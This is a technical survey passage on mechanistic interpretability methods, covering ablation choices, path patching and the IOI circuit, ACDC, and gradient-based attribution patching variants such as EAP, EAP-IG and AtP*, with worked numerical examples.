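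Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's activation into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so the two should nearly agree when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern in tests of grammar. The performance drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more in Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose average activations were near zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often further from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. Many comparisons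 of ablation methods use GPT-2, so they may overstate how much the choice matters in other models.

Most networks don't learn to treat a zero activation as missing information. Networks trained with dropout do, because dropout sets random activations to zero during training. But dropout also encourages components to duplicate one another's work, which makes behaviour harder to locate. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation anyway, to test what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. It treats the resulting damage only as evidence that the model depends on those heads.

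### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the network could do without a component's information. If two replacements both remove all of that information but one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from losing the information. They therefore replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage.

This gives a lower bound on the scores from zero, mean and resampling ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always holds a, and let a* be the constant with the smallest g. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so their scores are values of g and cannot be below g(a*). Resampling draws a at random, independently of the input, so its score is an average of values of g, which also cannot be below g(a*). The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement still depends on the input. In the invented example, the second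 pairing scored 0, below the optimal 2.25.

If the rest of the network is linear and the loss is squared distance, the best constant is the mean activation. There is no formula for real networks, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues do the same in *MIB*, with up to 1,000 training steps per component. Training may stop short of the true minimum, so a measured score can be somewhat too high.

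Li and Janson then replaced everything outside a proposed IOI circuit. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. They also compared automated search with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the search improved on the hand-built circuits by 29% on IOI and 42% on the greater-than task at the same size. Under the other methods, it found smaller circuits with 70% to 85% less loss than the hand-built ones. They think this suggests that spoofing had made good circuits look bad. That is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-built circuits are roughly right, which such scores are partly meant to test.

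They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding Gaussian noise. Restoring five attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. In a stretch of middle layers that seemed to matter little, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly, and sometimes restoring a single layer was enough to show an effect.

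Optimal ablation has limits, most of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component always carries strong, exact information, there may be no neutral constant. A trained constant might also trigger a mechanism the network does not normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated, so they would need retraining for each circuit, which is not feasible in a search over thousands of circuits.

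### Activations outside the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how far interventions push activations from those the network produces by itself. Its main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance that the points in one set must move to form another when they are matched to minimize that average. The paper compares natural activations with altered ones, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline.

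Three techniques were tested on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two classes of activation. Another replaces an activation with an approximate copy from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. The third swaps learned directions inside an activation. All three exceeded the baseline, but none is an ordinary ablation or a swap of a whole component, so the measurements do not show how those two methods compare with the baseline.

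Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural values of a set of neurons form a convex shape, swapping single neurons' values can produce a point outside it unless the shape is a box aligned with the axes, where any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the others. For example, suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

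In their account, leaving the natural range is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation that the researcher is making a claim about. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example has four activations, h1 to h4, that feed three units. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

- u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
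- u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs class A if the three units sum to more than zero. To turn class B into class A, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Case | h1 to h4 | u1, u2, u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
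| B, first input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered inputs give class A, as intended. But the first does so only through u3, which is zero on all four natural inputs, so the experiment would appear to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a test in only one context could miss the problem.

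Grant and colleagues test a remedy for methods that learn which directions to swap. During training, an extra penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate. In a small artificial task, training on the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and it can't be used with a plain ablation, which has no training step. They also say they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

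An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions depended on those pathways. They then tested whether two standard distances could pick out, among interventions that gave the intended answer, the ones that had worked through a planted pathway. The distances scored between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In many cases the misleading interventions were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

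It worked better to hold later neurons within their natural ranges and measure how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unnatural. In the unmodified models, no successful swap of a full activation depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring about pathways that rely on such neurons, but not about pathways that keep every neuron within its range, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind.

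### Counterfactual values in a new context

Counterfactual values avoid part of the problem because the network computed them on an ordinary input. By contrast, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes mean ablation as inserting "an activation that no input produces". Zhang and Nanda extend their worry about Gaussian noise to ablation in general. Li and Janson agree that counterfactual ablation limits conflicts when the two inputs share most of their tokens, but object that many behaviours have no obvious matched input and that a value from a similar input may still reveal something about the original.

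A natural value can still be inconsistent with the other activations. If we patch a head's output from a sentence about other names into the IOI sentence, the rest of the residual stream still comes from "Mary" and "John". Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so changing one nearly always creates a combination that would not occur naturally, even if each value is normal by itself.

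Vaidyanathan and colleagues put a limit on how much this can matter. They define the interaction as the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network, and prove that

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

The changes are the differences between the clean and corrupted runs, and the curvature is that of the output measure as a function of the residual stream. The interaction is therefore small if the two inputs are very similar, and zero if the later computation is linear.

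Noising and denoising test a component in opposite contexts, so comparing their results shows how large the problem is. In GPT-2 small, their rankings of heads correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.919 for IOI sentences with the names exchanged, and 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced them. Closely matched prompts therefore reduce the clash, but they also reveal fewer components.

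The clash can be small for a particular pair of components. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) altered an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small and measured how much this changed the effect of replacing a name mover's output with a fixed value. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory, and it covers a single connection.

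## Tracing effects along single connections

An activation patching score combines a component's effects along all routes to the model's output, so it can show that a head matters but not which later component used the head's output.

Consider an invented network with two components, F and G. F doubles the input x and adds the result to the residual stream. G then squares the stream's value, and the output is x + F + G. On the clean input, x = 1, so F gives 2, G gives (1 + 2)² = 9 and the output is 12. On the corrupted input, x = 0 and everything is 0. Putting F's corrupted value into the clean run lowers the output by 10. To split up that drop, we have to control which later parts of the network receive the corrupted value.

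| Where F's corrupted value goes | G | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| To G and the final sum | (1 + 0)² = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 10 |
| To the final sum only | 9 | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 2 |
| To G only | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 |

Most of F's effect passes through G, which ordinary patching of F could not have told us.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this in a real model. It measures how much one component, the sender, affects the output through another, the receiver. The receiver can be the residual stream at the end of the network or the query, key or value input of an attention head. A head weights each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key with the current position's query, then combines the positions' values using those weights. A sender can therefore change which positions the head attends to, through the head's queries or keys,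 or what information the head copies, through its values.

For a sender head in the IOI task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, but swap in the sender's output from the other sentence. Freeze every other attention head at its original output, and let the MLP layers and rescaling steps recompute.
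3. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with the sender back to normal. Overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified run.

Freezing the other heads stops a change in the sender from reaching the receiver through them. The MLP layers are not frozen, so a "direct" effect between two heads includes anything that passes through the MLP layers between them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

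Some studies measure a connection's effect on the receiving component but not on the network's final output. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Its path effects measure how much patching one head changes another head's output. Patching one first-layer head moved its four targets by 1.19 to 1.45, while patching another moved the same targets by 0.85 to 0.90. These measurements show which heads influence which, but a head can change another's output substantially without changing the classification much.

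### How the IOI circuit was traced

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for attention heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each stage, they studied where the new heads attended to work out what those heads did. They found 26 heads this way.

| Type of head | Number | Receiver through which they found it |
|---|---|---|
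| Name mover | 3 | Final residual stream |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final residual stream |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for one head) |
| Induction | 4 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for two heads) |
| Previous token | 2 | Keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final residual stream, after removal of the name movers |

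The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then traced only the name movers' queries and did not test the keys and values by path patching. This was sensible, since the values seemed simply to copy the name, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably hold little information about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) strongly affected the queries. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

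The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that reversed only one of them. The position signal proved more important. Reversing it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John", while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77.

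That signal comes from heads active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This requires a previous token head, which has already marked "went" as the word after "John". Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" identified two previous token heads.

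To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues applied their version of mean ablation to every head outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's attention heads, counting each head separately at each position. But it describes only the attention heads' part of the computation, because the MLP layers kept running throughout the test and the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

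The 87% is also limited evidence that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads fell only about 0.1 short of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The results were close for randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference.

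The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should confuse it. When an added sentence mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

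This kind of search is slow because every possible sender needs its own runs for every receiver. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) use an automatic version in which any head with an unusually large effect becomes a receiver in the next round. They first discard heads that seem irrelevant, which shrank the search by 56% on average and reduced the computation by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits performed similarly to those from the full search.

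### Testing any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths between input and output. Wherever two paths share a component, they duplicate it, until every path has its own copy of the input. The invented network has four paths:

output = G(F(x₄) + x₃) + F(x₂) + x₁

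With all four copies set to 1, the output is 12 as before. Setting only x₄ to 0 corrupts the path through F and then G, and the output drops by 8. Setting only x₃ to 0 corrupts the path that goes straight to G, for a drop of 5. Setting both to 0 gives a drop of 9 rather than 13, because G squares their sum. Path effects, like component effects, need not add up. (Pearl calls the effect of changing the input along chosen paths only a path-specific effect, and this procedure computes exactly that.)

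Researchers can use path patching to test an explanation by listing the paths that are supposed to matter, corrupting all the others, and checking that the output hardly changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction this way on two induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They measured how much the model's loss on each token changed when they corrupted the paths through these heads that the account leaves out, compared with corrupting every path through them. By this measure, the account explained only 28.2% of what the heads do.

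The tests also helped the researchers improve their account. They added paths through other first-layer heads, then let the heads match on the last three tokens instead of one. This brought the figure to 55.2%. One of the heads also tended to repeat earlier tokens whether or not the context matched, and including the paths for this behavior raised the figure to 73.5%.

A good score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of these components would pass the test, even though the remaining components also contribute to the vote.

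### The transformer as a graph of edges

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so automatic searches usually work with edges instead. The input to each component is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all earlier components. An edge therefore runs from every component to every later one, even if they are many layers apart. To patch the edge from u to v, we change only v's copy of that sum:

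patched input to v = normal input to v − clean output of u + corrupted output of u

Every other component still receives u's clean output.

In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer can receive input from the input embedding and from the 13 components in each of the 11 earlier layers, for a total of 144 sources. Each source has separate edges to the head's queries, keys and values, so that head alone has 432 incoming edges. The whole model has about 32,000 edges.

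This graph is now a standard starting point. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses it to study how a misleading anchor in the prompt makes a wrong option more competitive with the right one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) brings thirteen circuit-finding algorithms together in one software library.

### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search over edges with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works as follows:

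1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold.
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time and overwrite each with its value from the corrupted run.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the altered network. If overwriting the edge raises it by less than the threshold, leave the edge overwritten for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
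5. When no edges remain to test, the restored ones form the circuit.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Rejected edges stay corrupted, so later tests run in a more damaged network, and the order of the tests can affect the result. Suppose that A and B feed an OR gate, so either is enough to produce the output. If ACDC tests A's edge first, the output doesn't change and ACDC removes the edge. Overwriting B's edge then breaks the output, so ACDC keeps that one. If it tested B's edge first, it would keep A's edge instead. Order also affected the result in Conmy and colleagues' experiment on induction.

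Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, all of them in a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. These edges involved all five types of component in that circuit. However, Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-built circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. Many of the edges it missed may not matter, because that version connects every member of one group of components to every member of the next.

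The settings probably helped too. This run used the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years instead of the KL divergence. When ACDC was scored across a range of thresholds on how well it separated the hand-found edges from the others, with 1 as a perfect score, it got 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. The 68 correct edges therefore show what ACDC can do at a well-chosen threshold, and aren't a guide to how it would do when nobody knows the correct edges in advance.

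On the IOI task, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but no negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered the negative heads, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that the earlier study had not reported. The nine-head search used 50 sentences and took only eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, partly because it did not separate queries, keys and values. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Later methods avoid this by estimating edge effects from gradients.

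### Separate edges for each position

ACDC usually uses one edge for the connection between two components at all token positions, which can hide part of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues studied a small model that writes documentation for Python code, in which one attention head has different functions at two positions. ACDC found the head but could not separate its two functions.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two ways in which adding up an edge's scores across positions can mislead. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of 0, as if it had no effect, and an edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions outranks an edge that scores 10 at a single position. When they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, whereas using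 the same ranking method on different sentences changed only 3.9%. Using each edge's highest score instead of its total had a similar effect.

Their solution is to give every component a separate node at each position. Only attention moves information between positions, so edges that cross positions run through a head's keys and values. Suppose a head at the end of the sentence gives "Mary" 0.7 of its attention and "John" 0.3, and that their values are 4 and 1. The head's output is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. If patching the value edge from "Mary" changes its value to 0, the attention stays the same and the output falls to 0.3. Patching the key edge changes the attention instead. If each name then gets 0.5, the output is 2.5.

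The graph becomes much larger. For IOI sentences, it has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, so Haklay and colleagues estimate the scores from gradients.

Sentences of different lengths pose another problem, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can write the labels and apply them. When it was given information about which tokens mattered most to the network under study, its labels worked about as well as human ones. But the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so IOI sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary" need separate analyses.

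In tests on three tasks, circuits that distinguish positions matched the full model's answers at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore them, and on the greater-than task they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this gain comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores positions has to include each of its edges at every position.

### Isolating a single path

Even an edge at one position can belong to many paths. In the invented network, patching the edge from x to F lowers the output by 10, because F's new value reaches both G and the final sum. The path through F and then G accounts for 8 of this and the path from F straight to the output accounts for 2, but the edge score gives only the total.

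Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a path by passing a change along it from one component to the next, while everything off the path keeps its normal value. For a component f on the path,

change leaving f = f(normal input + change arriving) − f(normal input)

For the path from x through F and G, replacing x = 1 with x = 0 gives:

- change leaving x: 0 − 1 = −1
- change leaving F: F(1 − 1) − F(1) = 0 − 2 = −2
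- change leaving G: G(3 − 2) − G(3) = 1 − 9 = −8

The output falls from 12 to 4, the same result as setting only x₄ to 0. This calculation does not need a copy of the network for every path.

There are still too many paths to test, so the search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a path's effect does not grow as the path gets longer. Brunello and colleagues argue that longer paths usually matter less, but in a non-linear network the search could still discard a short path whose extension is important.

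With IPE, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the edges in the hand-built IOI circuit. These figures do not account for any extra components or edges that the search included. In the competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes, IPE did well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers and therefore many more possible paths. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search covered too few of those paths. The competition also scored edges rather than paths, so they had to sum the scores of all the paths that shared an edge.

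## Estimating many effects at once from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run of the network for every component or edge, which soon becomes impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, so patching each once would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches. The estimates are often good enough to find the important components, but some are badly wrong, and much of the later research is about predicting and correcting those errors.

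### The slope as an estimate

Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, with later components recomputing as usual. Patching replaces a with a′. Taylor's theorem splits the effect into parts:

M(a′) − M(a) = slope × (a′ − a) + ½ × curvature × (a′ − a)² + higher-order terms

The slope is the gradient of the output measure at a, and the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

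estimated effect = gradient × (a′ − a)

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so we multiply each number's change by its own gradient and add up the results.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the technique. The argument for it is that a well-chosen pair of inputs differs in one detail, so a patch should be a small change, and a network should respond almost linearly to small changes. The procedure is as follows:

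1. Run the network on the clean input and store every activation.
2. Do the same with the corrupted input.
3. In the run that would receive the patch, compute the gradient of the output measure for every activation. This takes one backward pass, the same operation that training uses to find gradients for the weights.
4. For each component, multiply the change in activation by the gradient.

The estimate can be inaccurate, as the invented network with components F and G shows. Its output is x + F + G, where F = 2x and G = (x + F)². On the clean input, x = 1 and F = 2, and patching F to 0 lowers the output by 10. At the clean values, the output rises at a rate of 7 as F increases, 1 directly and 6 through G. The patch changes F by −2, so the estimated change in output is −14. The estimate has the right sign but is 40% too large because G's slope with respect to F shrinks as F falls.

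Attribution patching takes far less computation than patching each component separately. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward runs, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward runs in total, and Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. Nanda admits that this comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and then look more closely at the ones that matter.

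On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the exact effects for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Replacing the whole stream at a position is a large change, and the rescaling step in each layer makes the effect of a change depend heavily on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer mostly extends the code for each token. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so values between two tokens' codes may mean little, and a straight-line estimate from one code to the other is unreliable.

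Nanda recommends the method for exploration, where researchers estimate every effect and then patch the highest-scoring components exactly. Exact patching reveals which of those effects were overestimated, but it misses components that weren't patched because their effects were underestimated.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. In edge attribution patching, or EAP, the score for the edge from u to v is

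EAP score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) × gradient with respect to v's input

One backward pass is still enough, because the input to v is a plain sum. Adding 1 to any term has the same effect as adding 1 to the total, so the gradient at v's input applies to every edge that enters v. In the invented network, the edge from F to G scores −2 × 6 = −12, and the edge from F to the final sum scores −2 × 1 = −2. The exact effects are −8 and −2, so only the estimate for the edge to G is wrong.

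Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report that EAP scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. ACDC takes minutes to hours.

Syed and colleagues build a circuit by keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores. They compared the results with circuits found by hand for the IOI, greater-than and Python documentation completion tasks. On average, EAP separated the edges in those circuits from the others better than ACDC did, although ACDC with KL divergence did better on one of the three tasks.

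EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the Python task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects and tended to be about double the exact values. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved some of the most overrated edges from their clean to their corrupted values, the effect levelled off along the way, so the initial slope exaggerated it. But finding a circuit only requires the right edges to score highest, so it matters little if all the scores are too large. Running ACDC on just the edges that EAP had kept improved the result further.

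EAP also fails with some output measures. The KL divergence from the clean run is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference instead.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A zero slope can also make the estimate miss the effect of a single component. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the slope at a = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × (−2) = 0.

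Integrated gradients, originally a method for scoring inputs, averages the slope along the path between the two values. Here the slope is 0 on the half of the path above 1 and 1 on the half below it, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is exactly right. This works for any smooth function of one activation, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, we can only average the slope at a few points. With a = 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, two of the five slopes are 1, so the estimate is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8.

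Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with EAP to create EAP-IG. They blend the clean and corrupted input embeddings in several proportions, run the network on each blend, and average the gradients at v's input:

EAP-IG score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) × average gradient with respect to v's input

Five blends were enough in the paper's tests, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the slope is no longer zero once the input moves away from the clean one.

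There is a catch. Blending the inputs moves every component at once, so the gradient for one edge also depends on how far the other components have moved. Zhang and Wang point out that the resulting scores mix in interactions between components and no longer estimate the effect of patching one edge alone. The invented network shows the difference:

| Edge | Exact effect | EAP | EAP-IG with many steps |
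|---|---|---|---|
| x to G | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| F to G | −8 | −12 | −6 |
| F to the final sum | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The EAP-IG scores for the two edges into G add up to −9, which is the effect of changing both inputs together. The edges' exact effects add up to −13. EAP-IG is closer than EAP to the exact effect for the edge from F to G, but EAP is closer for the edge from x to G.

Hanna and colleagues found similarly mixed results in GPT-2 small. On all six tasks, EAP-IG scores correlated better with exact patching effects than EAP scores did, with correlations above 0.8. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently lower, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only on roughly the top 50 edges.

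Those few edges seem to matter a great deal, because EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on the greater-than task, and at least 0.2 at every circuit size on the task of naming a capital city's country. It was largest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP circuits of 100 or 200 edges contained no complete path from input to output. That task depends on the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP had scored too low.

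On IOI, neither method was good enough. With the logit difference as the measure, circuits based on exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6. (How much EAP-IG scores vary from one set of prompts to another is a separate question.)

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses in the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They traced the misses to two causes and proposed a fix for each, calling the improved method AtP\*.

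One cause is saturation in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and one scores 6 higher than the other. The softmax then gives the higher-scoring position 0.998 of the attention. If a corrupted query removes the difference, that share falls to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at 6, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015. The estimate for the query is about 34 times too small.

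AtP\* skips the linear approximation for this step. It computes the attention weights that the corrupted query and the clean keys would produce, then multiplies the change in those weights by their gradient. It does the same for each key, using the corrupted key and clean queries. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward runs, because only the attention weights need recomputing.

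The other kind of miss occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through a later layer, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10. In a network with 24 layers, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The combined score is (10 + 0 + 22 × 0.1) / 23 = 0.53. This is about half the true effect, but large enough that a researcher might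 check the component.

Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how much computation it takes to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and the two fixes helped further. For attention in Pythia-12B on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, most of the improvement came from recomputing attention. On the same prompt, GradDrop greatly raised the ranks of three important neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is good evidence that their direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain why it ranked low without GradDrop.

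Attribution patching worked only somewhat less well when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated, which suggests that it does not depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop was less useful on sets of many prompts, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt and tends to average out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend the attention fix alone when scoring attention, and plain attribution patching when scoring neurons. They are less confident about whole layers, where the changes are larger and exact patching is often feasible anyway.

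Even AtP\* can miss components, so the paper that introduced it also describes a check. After setting aside the highest-scoring components, a researcher patches random subsets of the rest. The results give an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect still undiscovered.

### Changing the backward pass

AtP\* uses ordinary gradients for most of the network. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces them with propagation coefficients, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang explain in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). These coefficients come from an older method that traces an output back through a network using rules specific to each kind of operation. For an activation function, one common rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

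In the saturation example, the output at a = 2 is 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, whereas the slope gave 0. The estimate is exact here only because the function passes through zero. If a fell from 2 to 0.5 instead, the rule would give −0.75, while the true change would be −0.5.

GIM alters the backward pass through the softmax and the rescaling steps. The softmax is a problem because attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose a head gives 0.49 of its attention to each of two positions with the value 1, and 0.02 to a position with the value 0. Its output is 0.98. If we remove the first position, the second takes up most of its share and the output falls only to 0.96. Removing only the second has the same effect, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Ordinary gradients give both positions little credit, and GIM removes the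 part of the softmax gradient that causes this.

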